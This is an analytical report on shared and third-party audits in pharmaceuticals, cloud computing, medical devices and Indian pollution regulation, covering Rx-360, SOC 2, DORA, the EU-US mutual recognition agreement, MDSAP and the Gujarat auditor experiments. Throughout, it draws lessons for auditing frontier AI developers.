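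Rx-360's audit reports stay on sale indefinitely, and buyers decide for themselves whether a report is too old. Rx-360 can commission a new audit only when customers agree to sponsor it. A report on a chemical plant may stay reasonably accurate for three years, which one supplier mentions as the usual interval between audits. A report on an AI developer that changes its models every few weeks would need an expiry date, or a rule about which changes invalidate it.

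Credits are meant to reward the companies that sponsor an audit first. Members earn them dollar for dollar when they sponsor an audit and can spend them on later audits and licences. Rx-360 reported in 2022 that GSK had gathered nearly $100,000 in credits. According to Smith, GSK's credits in 2023 exceeded its combined spending that year on audit sponsorship and membership dues.

GSK's audits still cost money, because someone has to pay for the auditor's time, and credits only move that cost from one company to another. Credits may also steer sponsors towards the wrong factories. Smith explains that sponsorship often ends up costing nothing if a company picks audits "that are likely to be licensable", which suggests that the credits depend at least partly on later sales. Reports on popular suppliers sell best, so sponsors are least likely to recover their money on the small suppliers that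 hardly anyone audits, which were half of the founders' problem.

Membership makes sense mainly for companies that license many audits. Rx-360's *Member Prospectus* (2026) lists annual dues of $34,761 for large makers of finished products, $13,925 for smaller ones and for contract manufacturers, and $6,957 for suppliers and for companies with no product on sale yet. A large drug maker would need 14 licences a year for the discount alone to cover its dues.

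### What a supplier saves

The best figures on savings come from an anonymous supplier in Rx-360's 2024 case study, a source with an obvious interest in reporting favourable results. Customers licensed reports on the supplier's sites 85 times in 2023. The supplier assumed that each licence saved it one customer audit costing $5,000, for a total saving of $425,000. Each site accounted for between 2 and 21 of these licences.

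Customers licensed one site's previous report 17 times in the first year. Counting the sponsors too, the site estimated that it had saved 57 person-days, the time three employees would spend on 19 one-day audits. This excludes time spent preparing for audits and answering findings.

The $425,000 saving assumes that each of the 85 licences replaced a visit, which is doubtful. Another of the supplier's sites still hosts about 30 customer audits a year and turns many requests away. Customers who could not get onto its schedule accept the Rx-360 report instead, but their licences save the site nothing because they would not have visited. If only half of the 85 licences replaced a visit, the saving falls to $212,500. The rest of the benefit goes to customers who would otherwise have had no report.

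The length of the shared audit also matters. At the launch meeting, Martin VanTrieste, the Amgen executive who became the consortium's founding chair, promised that fewer and more thorough audits would replace "numerous 1 or 2 day audits". Customers may well learn more than they did before if the shared auditor stays for a week. If the visit lasts only a day or two, customers save time but lose the other auditors' chances of catching a defect.

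### How many companies use it

VanTrieste estimated in 2009 that the consortium would need at least 50 paying members. A year later it had 34, according to the list attached to the lawyers' letter, and by 2023 it had more than 100. The number of audits grew slowly at first. Five years after the launch, *Supplier Audit Program Marks Progress* (Wechsler, 2014) reported about 25 to 30 joint audits a year. Rx-360 had just brought in BSI Supply Chain Solutions to manage the audits and aimed for more than 100 in the coming year. VanTrieste thought that thousands of suppliers could benefit, but said that the consortium was "not close to that."

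Rx-360 very probably missed that target. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Rx 360 International Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Consortium* show revenue of $1.58 million in the year to July 2014 and $1.71 million the following year, a rise of about 9%. If the number of audits had more than tripled, revenue should have risen much more, unless BSI billed the sponsors directly. By 2019, revenue had fallen to $1.47 million.

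After that it more than tripled, to $4.97 million in 2024. This total is a rough guide to the volume of audits, since it mixes dues, sponsorships and licences. Even if all the money had come from licences at the members' price, it would have paid for about 2,000 licences, not counting any that members bought with credits. Separate audits remain common. Piramal Pharma Solutions (2026), a single contract manufacturer, advertises that it completed more than 200 customer audits across its network.

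VanTrieste gave two reasons for the slow start. Some suppliers feared that joint audits would damage their relations with customers, and leading drug makers were reluctant to stop doing their own audits. That reluctance is understandable because the law holds a drug maker responsible no matter who does the audit. A company with its own quality staff also learns things on a visit that are left out of reports. Sharing older reports, which members could deposit for others to read, was even harder. The collection held more than 200 reports by 2014, but companies felt possessive about those on their key suppliers, even with the secrets removed.

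The later growth seems to have come from individual audits becoming harder to arrange during the pandemic. GSK's supplier quality compliance manager told Rx-360 that suppliers had pushed back against audits when staff were ill and overstretched, but accepted joint ones because these combined several customers in one visit. Smith likewise lists access and travel problems among the reasons GSK used the programme. Companies used to doing their own audits apparently gave up the habit only when it became much harder to maintain. AI developers' customers mostly have no such habit, which may make sharing easier to start.

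All of these figures count audits, licences and dollars. They don't show how often joint audits find or miss serious defects. One way to check would be to compare joint audit reports with what FDA inspectors later found at the same sites.

Rx-360 nevertheless makes claims about rigour in *Strengthening Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Oversight Through Third-Party Auditing*, a brief for US legislators published in May 2026. The brief asks legislators to encourage third-party audits without making them compulsory. It promotes the consortium's own service and contains no data on defects. Rx-360 argues that a supplier might disclose more problems to a neutral auditor than to a customer, because the customer could use the findings to negotiate a lower price. This is plausible, particularly for small suppliers, but untested.

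The brief also describes third-party audits as free of the conflicts of interest that come with commercial auditing, and the accompanying slides, *Third-Party Audits for Ensuring Pharmaceutical Quality Across the Supply Chain*, use the word "eliminates". This is an overstatement, because suppliers are members of Rx-360 and have seats on its board. They can also refuse an audit, and they decide who may license a report that Rx-360 wants to sell. These arrangements leave a conflict of interest, though a weaker one than if the supplier hired the auditor.

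### Certificates, and what the European regulator accepts

Other schemes in the drug industry put the controls in different places. EXCiPACT certifies suppliers of excipients, the inactive ingredients of a medicine. The supplier hires an approved certification body, which audits it against EXCiPACT's standard and issues a three-year certificate, with shorter audits in the years between. Nobody has to recruit sponsors, and one certificate can serve any number of customers. The drawback is that the supplier pays its own auditor, so much depends on how strictly EXCiPACT supervises the certification bodies. APIC, a European trade association of companies that make active ingredients, instead certifies individual auditors to audit against ICH Q7.

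The EMA expects a drug maker to evaluate both the auditor and the full report, whichever scheme it uses, so a certificate alone would not be enough. An Rx-360 licence comes much closer, because the package contains most of what the drug maker has to evaluate. But a company that buys the report two years later had no say in the audit's scope, so it must check that the auditor looked at the right building and ingredient. It must also judge how serious each "Other" finding is, because the EMA expects a grading that the report does not supply.

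### Cloud computing

Cloud providers resemble AI developers more closely than ingredient factories do. A few companies serve many thousands of customers from the same systems, which they change constantly. They could not let every customer send auditors, partly because one customer's auditor might see another customer's data.

Service providers usually document their controls for customers in a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which always include security and can also include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The provider describes its system and its controls, such as how it removes a departing employee's access, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on them. The opinion in a Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers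 whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. The provider pays for the report once and gives it to customers under a confidentiality agreement.

Sharing one SOC 2 report among many customers is cheap for everyone, but the provider chooses the auditor, the services in scope and the optional criteria. The report may also leave out the provider's subcontractors, and it usually lists controls that customers must operate for the system to be secure. A customer who only checks that the report exists can miss all of this.

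For a frontier developer, SOC 2 could cover who has access to customers' data and perhaps part of how the company protects its model weights. Its criteria were not written to establish whether a model helps people make weapons or behaves deceptively. In 2026 the AICPA and AIUC, a company that sets a standard for AI agents and works with insurers, introduced an offering that combines a SOC 2 report on a company's security with tests of how its AI agents behave. Those tests would have to be repeated when the underlying model changes, much more often than a yearly report on access controls.

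European bank regulators have been less willing to let customers rely on the provider's own report. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing allowed banks to use a provider's certificates and reports, and pooled audits organised by several customers. For critical or important functions, however, a bank was not to rely solely on the provider's reports over time. It had to check that the report was current and covered the systems and key controls the bank depended on, and that the auditor was competent. It also had to keep the contractual right to request a wider scope and to carry out its own audit.

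The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made much of this binding law for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Contracts for critical or important functions must give the firm, or a third party it appoints, unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the two sides may agree on another form of assurance. The detailed rules under DORA again permit pooled audits and third-party reports, but firms still may not rely on certificates and reports alone over time for those functions. The firm remains fully responsible for its own compliance.

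Banks and insurers audit large cloud providers together through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. The auditors work for the customers, so the provider cannot pressure them by withholding a fee. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC's glossary, this is a second-party audit, closer to Rx-360's joint audits than to SOC 2. Unlike in Rx-360, the customers know one another and can discuss what they find. This kind of pooling suits large firms with their own audit departments. A small company that builds on an AI model has no auditors to send and would depend on whatever report the larger customers agreed to share.

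The right to a separate audit is valuable even if a bank never uses it, because a provider has more reason to produce a good shared report when it knows its customers can conduct their own audits. Few customers of an AI developer could negotiate such a right, which is why the law requires it in finance.

DORA also adds oversight that no group of customers could arrange. European supervisory authorities designate the technology providers on which the financial system most depends. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the big American cloud companies. A lead overseer can demand information from these providers and inspect their premises. The providers pay fees to cover the cost but have no say in who examines them.

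## Programme records: regulators that accept one another's inspections

Public inspectors duplicate one another's work too. When medicines regulators from Australia, Europe and the United States compared their records for 2005 to 2008, they found 85 ingredient factories outside their regions that more than one of them had inspected. At 46 of these, two regulators' inspections were within a year of each other, and at eight they were in the same month, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Final report on the International API inspection Pilot Programme* (2011).

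Drug regulators first tried sharing information about their work. The EU and the United States later agreed to accept each other's inspections, once each had assessed the other's inspectors. Medical device regulators instead jointly supervise private firms, which do one audit for all the regulators.

### Shared plans for ingredient factories

The pilot programme ran from December 2008 to December 2010. The regulators kept a common list of 642 factories, with the dates of each one's last and next planned inspections. They exchanged 93 inspection reports, 50 of which went from the FDA to European authorities, and carried out nine joint inspections. Regulators widened a planned inspection to cover ingredients that another regulator wanted checked only twice, because inspectors had little time for extra products. Joint inspections needed so much preparation that they did not always free anyone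 for other work.

The permanent programme grew out of this pilot. EMA's *Report on the International Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Inspection Programme 2011–2016* (2018) counts 458 factories of interest to at least two participants, 391 of them in India or China. The participants inspected these factories 1,333 times in six years, an average of 2.9 visits each. At 205 factories with clean records, or 45% of the total, two or more authorities still inspected within two years of each other. Some of these visits had different scopes, so not all were wasteful. EMA counted another 46 factories separately because they had failed an inspection, and most regulators want to inspect such factories themselves.

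EMA concluded that the programme had kept duplication "in check", but the figures can't show a decline because the earlier count covered fewer authorities over a shorter period. Most participants kept no record of the inspections they cancelled after reading another authority's report. EDQM, a European body that certifies the quality of drug ingredients, did keep records. In 2016 it dropped planned inspections after taking account of 36 inspections by EU authorities, and it postponed visits to 22 sites that participants from outside the EU had inspected.

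Some of the remaining duplication occurred because the list was out of date or planners did not check it. In other cases the regulator knew about the earlier inspection but had to carry out its own, for instance because a company had applied for an EU certificate. Germany's coordinating body left the programme after the pilot because it would have needed confidentiality commitments with the inspectorate of every German state. Regulators evidently need both a copy of a foreign report and the legal authority to use it. The regulators in the programme still thought the model useful enough to start a similar pilot for sterile medicines in December 2019 (NovaMedica, 2019).

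### How the EU and the FDA assessed each other's inspectors

In 1998, the EU and the United States signed an agreement to recognise each other's GMP inspections, but they never fully carried it out. They replaced its chapter on medicines in 2017. Under the new text, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (2017), each side relies on an inspectorate from the other only after assessing it. EU law sets common rules, but each member country has its own inspectors, so the FDA assessed every country separately.

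The FDA started from the EU's own system of checks, in which auditors from two countries examine the inspectorate of a third. The auditors go along on a real factory inspection and use 78 indicators to judge how the inspectorate works (FDA, *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement*, 2023). The FDA first watched British and Norwegian auditors examine Sweden's inspectorate, according to RAPS (2017), a society of regulatory professionals.

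Each country then sent the FDA the audit report, four of its own inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors who wrote them, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest, the inspectorate's main procedures and an inventory of its factories. The FDA had 70 days to decide once it had an English translation. It had two assessment teams, so it could handle two countries at a time.

To pass, an inspectorate had to meet seven criteria:

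- it has the legal power to inspect against a GMP standard
- it manages conflicts of interest ethically
- it can evaluate and reduce risks
- it keeps proper oversight of the factories in its territory
- it has enough resources and uses them
- its inspectors can recognise practices that might harm patients
- it has the means to protect the public from bad medicines

An inspectorate did not have to copy the FDA's procedures. The EU had only one authority to assess, the FDA, and applied the same criteria to it by auditing it and comparing the two sides' laws.

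A 2012 US law allows the FDA to share inspection reports containing trade secrets with foreign governments without the company's consent, if it first certifies that the recipient government can protect those secrets. Regulators that wanted to exchange full audit reports on AI developers would probably need a similar law, since those reports could describe weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

The deadlines in the 2017 text helped the FDA finish its assessments. Recognition could begin on 1 November 2017 only if the FDA had completed at least eight assessments, and the arrangement would lapse in July 2019 if the FDA had not completed all 28, provided that the countries had sent their papers on time. The FDA recognised the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline. This was five years after the FDA began observing audits and 21 years after the first agreement.

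### What the agreement covers

The agreement covers routine inspections of factories that make marketed medicines and their active ingredients. When one side accepts the other's inspection report, it relies on the facts in the report but decides for itself how to respond. After the same inspection, an EU authority might issue a statement that keeps the factory's products off the market while the FDA sends a warning letter, which is only advisory.

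Both sides can still inspect any factory in the other's territory, although they have agreed to do so only as an exception. Either side can also:

- request a report, which the other must send within 30 days
- ask the other to make a new inspection, and go itself if the other declines
- reject a report, with reasons, if it looks inconsistent or if product defects suggest that the inspectors missed something
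- suspend its recognition of an inspectorate

The FDA also still does its own inspections before it approves a drug. These inspections check the data in a particular application, which a routine visit by another regulator would not cover. Similarly, a government might accept a foreign report on how an AI developer guards its model weights but still run its own tests on a new model before buying or licensing it.

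Regulators have widened the agreement slowly. They extended it to veterinary medicines in May 2023 for 16 EU countries, and the FDA finished assessing the rest in May 2026, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The agreement still excludes vaccines and medicines derived from human plasma, though the two sides were due to consider including them by July 2022. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) describes work on adding them as still under way in 2025.

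The most useful extension may be that of October 2025, which allows EU authorities to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections outside the United States. Before then, they had used the agreement only for factories in the United States, although most of the ingredient factories that several regulators wanted to inspect were in India and China.

### How many inspections it has replaced

*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that the FDA deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European inspection reports. EU inspectors made another 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA made 14 for the EU. These figures cover about 25 months, and for most of that time the FDA had not yet recognised every EU country. The FDA's routine inspections in the EU fell by 25% in 2019, according to its annual quality report for that year, quoted in *MRA: 25% less FDA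 Inspection in the EU*.

These savings are real, but they don't account for the work of setting up the agreement. Abdoo, an FDA official, acknowledges that it took time and resources to develop but does not say how much. If each of the 28 assessments had taken the FDA 100 working days and each deferred inspection had saved it 20, the FDA would have spent 2,800 days on the assessments and saved 3,140 in the first two years. If each country had only a few factories, the same assessments might never have saved as much time as they took. A regulator that wants to rely on foreign audits of four or five AI developers would have to keep the assessment much simpler, or use it for other industries as well.

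Under the rules, a company that imports a medicine from the United States into the EU no longer has to retest each batch if the required tests took place in the United States. EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* states that such agreements lower manufacturers' costs but gives no amount. Factories may benefit less than regulators. In a 2024 survey by EFPIA, the European association of research-based drug companies, each inspectorate made fewer inspections but the total rose because more countries were sending inspectors.

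The effect on safety is harder to establish. The FDA says it moves the inspectors freed up to higher-risk factories, which could help a great deal. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a second independent visit to a factory raises the chance of catching a serious defect from 70% to 91%, while a first visit to a factory that nobody else inspects raises it from zero to 70%. But if the inspectors are cut instead of moved, the first factory loses its second visit and no other factory gains one.

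The agencies' published counts are not enough to tell which of these happened. Abdoo reports that a committee of the US National Academies, which the FDA had asked to examine such agreements around the world, found surprisingly little data on their successes and problems. He agreed that the FDA needed more than operational counts.

### One private audit for five device regulators

In the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use the same audit of a device maker's factory. Private firms do the audits. The regulators had good reason to supervise these firms closely, because a private firm had certified the French maker of the defective PIP breast implants.

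MDSAP's *Guidance for regulatory Authority Assessors on the Method of Assessment* (2019) sets out how the regulators examine an audit firm. They review its documents, then visit its head office to check its procedures, records and staff competence. They also watch its auditors audit a factory. Brazilian workshop slides show three of these witnessed audits in the initial assessment and at least one more at each later stage. At the same workshop, Ishibashi (2026) described Japan's experience in *Using MDSAP in reliance*.

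The regulators choose which audits to watch, and may pick a factory with risky devices or known problems, or a particular auditor. Their assessors do not speak to the device maker or interfere with the audit, and they give the audit firm their findings only after reviewing its report. The regulators return to the firm's head office every year and can add a special assessment if something worries them. They also grade the firm's own failings and can end its recognition, under rules from IMDRF (2021), the international forum of device regulators that designed the programme.

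All the audit firms follow the same public manual. Auditors begin with the company's management, then look at how the company handles complaints and product failures. They use what they learn to choose which designs, production processes and suppliers to examine. They also check whether the company follows each country's rules on registering devices and reporting accidents. Each task in the manual refers to a clause of ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, or to a national requirement.

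The number of tasks that apply also largely determines how long the audit lasts, which stops audit firms from competing for clients by offering shorter visits. The disadvantage is that a small company faces many of the same tasks as a large one, although the regulators allow some reductions for small sites. A common manual may also lead all 15 firms to miss the same problems.

The auditors grade each failing from 1 to 5 by a fixed rule. A failing in a part of the quality system that directly affects the device starts at 3, and one with only an indirect effect starts at 1. The grade rises by one if a recent audit found the same failing, by one if the company has no written procedure, and by one if it has released faulty devices, up to 5. A company with no procedure for handling complaints would get a 4, or a 5 if it had also shipped faulty devices. Rx-360 uses only two categories, so readers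 of its reports have to judge much more of a failing's seriousness for themselves.

If an audit firm finds a grade 5 failing, more than two grade 4 failings, signs of fraud or a threat to public health, it must alert the regulators within five working days. Brazil's regulator then opens an investigation and may suspend the product or inspect the factory itself. The firm has 45 days to deliver the full report. AI auditors would also need to report a dangerous finding about a model before their full report is ready, and rules for them, such as California's, could impose a similar duty.

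### What offsets payment by the device maker

Under MDSAP, the device maker chooses and pays one of the recognised firms, so a maker that dislikes a strict firm can look for a more lenient one. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system in their survey that lets the audited party choose and pay its auditor also required some form of accreditation for auditors. They list neither compulsory rotation of auditors nor public disclosure of results for MDSAP.

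Several features make it harder for an auditor to be lenient. The regulators get the report themselves, so the maker cannot hide it. The tasks, the time and the grades leave the auditor less discretion. The FDA can also ask an audit firm to look into a whistleblower's complaint, so the maker doesn't control all the questions.

The threat of losing recognition could be the strongest protection. About 7,600 sites take part, an average of roughly 500 for each audit firm. In the simple model of an auditor's incentives, an auditor with 500 clients does better to be honest whenever the chance of exposure is above 0.2%. The calculation treats every site as a separate client and assumes that regulators would exclude a firm that hundreds of factories depend on. They might hesitate, because those factories would all need a new auditor at once.

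The risk of exposure is the weaker part of the threat. The firms carried out 31,426 audits between January 2018 and May 2025, or about 4,200 a year. If the regulators watch one or two audits by each firm every year, they see less than 1% of the total. A witnessed audit can show whether an auditor is able to find defects, but it is weaker evidence of what the same auditor reports when no regulator is present, because auditors know when they are being watched.

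### Canada's requirement, and who saves

Few device makers volunteered at first. The pilot needed about 330 sites by the end of 2016, but by July 2015 only 45 had asked to join, according to RAPS. Canada then made the programme compulsory for all but the lowest-risk devices, replacing an older national scheme that also used private auditors. The change took full effect in 2019.

| Approximate date | Sites taking part |
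|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 229 |
| End of 2017 | 793 |
| End of 2018 | 2,981 |
| Mid-2019 | 4,141 |
| Mid-2025 | 7,357 |
| Early 2026 | 7,646 |

Participation almost quadrupled in 2018, the last year before Canada's deadline. Levy, Pilgrim and Loh (2026) report that growth had slowed to 4.2% by the year to mid-2025, that only Canada requires the programme so far, and that Brazil may require it for foreign manufacturers. The Canadian rule is very probably why most participants joined, because the other regulators had offered device makers fewer inspections since 2014 with little response.

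The clearest measured reduction in regulators' work comes from South Korea, an affiliate of the programme. In 2025 it used MDSAP reports to waive 40 on-site inspections, according to Korean slides from the same workshop as Ishibashi's talk. It still reviews the documents, and it inspects the factory if the audit found one failing graded 5 or two graded 4. Korea also allows a combined audit, in which the auditors examine the common requirements once and spend extra days on the Korean ones.

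The FDA's savings are less clear. It accepts an MDSAP audit in place of a routine inspection, and participating firms accounted for 37% of device shipments into the United States in 2025, counted by customs line. But the FDA's slides don't include the number of inspections avoided. Only 53% of participating sites are registered with the FDA, and it would not have inspected all of those every year. The total of 31,426 audits measures activity rather than savings, and each audit cost a device maker money.

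Much of the cost has moved from taxpayers to manufacturers. The FDA does not charge a company for a routine inspection, whereas an MDSAP participant pays for an audit every year. A manufacturer that sells in all five countries may still benefit, because one visit replaces several and comes at a predictable time. One that sells only in Canada has no other regulators' visits to replace. The fee is hardest on small companies, which often sell in few markets and have less revenue to cover it.

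In a Japanese survey from 2024, 85% of respondents said that MDSAP had let them reduce on-site audits, and 67.5% felt a cost benefit. Ishibashi gives neither the number of respondents nor separate results for small makers, and a sample of only 40 could produce both percentages. The survey recorded opinions rather than amounts, and companies that had left the programme or never joined probably didn't answer. Companies that sell in Europe face a further cost because the EU is only an observer of the programme and requires its own certification. Regulators are exploring combined audits, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026).

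No independent evaluation appears to have tested whether MDSAP audits catch as many serious defects as government inspections. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* reports that the programme's own governing council judged the pilot a success on criteria set in advance. The FDA sometimes sends investigators to a factory after reading an MDSAP report, so it could use its files to compare their findings with the auditors'. Those factories are unusual, so it would also have to inspect some at random.

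### Public inspectors and supervised private ones

A factory in Spain cannot replace the Spanish inspectorate with a more lenient one. The inspectorate can also stop production, while a private auditor can only refuse a certificate and alert the regulators. Private auditors are therefore checked more often. MDSAP's regulators visit each audit firm every year, while EU inspectorates must undergo an audit every five or six years to keep the FDA's recognition.

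Public inspectors have conflicts of interest of their own. A government may want to protect a large local employer, or an AI company it sees as a national champion. A regulator may also avoid suspending another country's inspectorate, even when it has doubts, because suspension is a diplomatic act. Dropping a private audit firm is easier, at least if other firms can take over its clients.

To accept one another's AI inspections, governments would each need inspectors with legal powers, and they would need a common standard to inspect against. Government AI institutes have tested some models together, which is closer to the joint inspections of ingredient factories than to the EU-US agreement. Supervised private auditors could start sooner, since MDSAP's regulators needed only to agree on the manual and share the work of checking the auditing firms.

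The small number of frontier developers would let regulators watch a larger share of audits, but it would also make dishonest auditors harder to deter. Suppose two firms each audit three developers twice a year. Regulators that watched two audits by each firm would see a third of all audits, compared with less than 1% in MDSAP. But each firm would have only three clients to lose, so the chance of exposure needed to deter a dishonest auditor would rise from 0.2% to 33%. That makes it more important that someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

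## Experiments: changing who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when companies can't choose their own pollution auditors. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for about half of 473 factories, picked at random. They also sent a second team to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, so they could compare reported pollution with actual pollution.

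### An audit that cost less than its own measurements

Since 1996, a court order has required Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, the plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and send their report to the plant and the regulator.

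Gujarat's system already had safeguards, including accreditation and compulsory rotation. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification. Yet auditors, plants and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Industry had even gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

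The prices supported this view. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements and making up the numbers.

### Four changes at once

The researchers took all the plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to these private audits. For 233 of them, they changed the system in four ways:

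- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

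The other 240 plants, the control group, kept hiring their own auditors. In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems, and in the second year 15 of 34 did.

The new fee was generous by local standards but didn't make honest work especially profitable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it paid auditors 21,000 rupees more per plant than the usual system did, but that doing the job properly cost them 26,000 more in travel, sampling and laboratory tests. An auditor that took the higher fee and still invented its readings would have earned the most if nobody checked.

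### Readings just under the limit

Towards the end of the second year, the second team also measured pollution at some control plants, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results. The clearest evidence of false reporting concerned particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke. Auditors hired by the plants put 73% of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and 7% above it. The second team found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

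Results for all pollutants together were similar but less extreme. The last row of this table shows the share of readings over the limit in the audit reports divided by the share over the limit in the second team's measurements.

| Readings at the end of the second year | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
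| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit, according to the second team | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to the second team | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Violations reported, relative to violations measured | 35% | 86% |

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, and particulate readings still bunched below the limit more than they should have.

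The reforms increased rigour, defined earlier as the chance that an auditor would find and report a violation. They probably made auditors more likely to find violations, as well as to report them, since an auditor that never takes a sample has no findings to conceal.

The exact figures should be treated with caution. The researchers chose the control plants for the repeat measurements partly to cover auditors who worked under both systems, so 29% may not be the rate for all of Gujarat. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, which would make an honest auditor's reading lower than that of an unannounced second team. But advance notice would not explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, and plants under the reformed system had the same notice.

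Better auditors might also have volunteered for the reformed system, so Duflo and colleagues compared the reports of audit firms that worked under both systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed system. An estimate based on the gap between auditors' readings and the second team's was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

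### Which change mattered

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues considered the sample too small to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. Higher pay without checks could become extra profit for the auditor or a kickback to the plant. If auditors faced checks but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still be good for business. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old market price, they couldn't afford to do the laboratory tests.

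The accuracy bonuses are a partial exception because they began a year after the rest. Pollution readings in the reformed group had been falling from season to season, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonuses started, reported pollution in that group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar rise in the control group. This was a large change, given that auditors in the control group understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations.

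The bonus may not have caused all of the jump. To explain the bonus formula, the researchers first applied it to each auditor's readings from the first year. Auditors therefore learned how accurate they had been, and that their accuracy was being measured, at about the time their pay began to depend on it. The researchers also reassigned auditors in the year the bonus began. The timing is good evidence that scoring auditors on accuracy helps, but weaker evidence that they also need a bonus.

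The repeat checks alone seem to have improved auditors' accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one control plant became more accurate at others, where they had not expected checks. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

Neither Rx-360 nor the medical-device programme uses the full package. In particular, neither routinely sends a second team to repeat an audit.

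### Less pollution, from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a reduction nearly twice as large. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues prefer the larger estimate because those plants had long records of violations and other high readings.

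Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution could fall so much without more plants meeting the standard because some plants were far above it. For one measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and the average at plants that discharged without further treatment was 191. If the average effect on water pollution applied to this measure, that average would fall by about 61 milligrams, to 130, still more than four times the limit.

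The dirtiest plants responded most because the regulator punished large violations much more severely than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants less than 50% over the limit, so those plants had little to fear from an honest report. For plants at over ten times the limit, the share was more than 70%.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reforms at about $1,300 per plant, including new pollution-control equipment, and the benefit to society at $7,300. They describe these figures as far from definitive. The flat audit fee was almost double what control plants paid. Audits under the old system had been cheap largely because auditors skipped the work.

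### Twice as many inspections

The same economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on inspections by the regulator's own staff. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how they doubled the rate of inspection at some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, since they found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator had chosen itself. When it chose for itself, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits to those it expected to be the dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of these choices. In their simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator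 achieved this even though it knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better monitoring would have helped it further.

Assigning auditors at random was useful in one experiment because it stopped plants from picking lenient ones. But in the other experiment, choosing which plants to inspect at random was wasteful, since inspectors went to many places where they would find nothing that led to a serious penalty. A scheme for AI could assign auditors at random and still let the auditor, or a regulator, decide which models and safeguards to examine most closely. Some random checks would still be useful, because a regulator that only looks where it expects trouble will miss problems elsewhere.

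### Laboratory experiments on independence

Laboratory experiments can test separately the changes that the Gujarat experiment had to combine. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, changed only who hired and fired the auditor in a simulated market. They could observe directly when an auditor compromised its independence, which is rarely possible in real audits. Auditors did so significantly less often when investors hired and fired them than when managers did. This supports letting the parties who rely on an audit choose the auditor, although a laboratory market leaves out the problem of getting thousands of customers to agree on one.

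The formal right to choose may also matter less than who has influence in practice. Companies often let a committee of the board appoint the auditor, and some regulators have proposed requiring companies to rotate auditors or put the contract out to tender. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) warns that such rules may not work if managers still have a strong say in the appointment. An AI developer would have this problem if its board picked the auditor from a shortlist drawn up by the chief executive.

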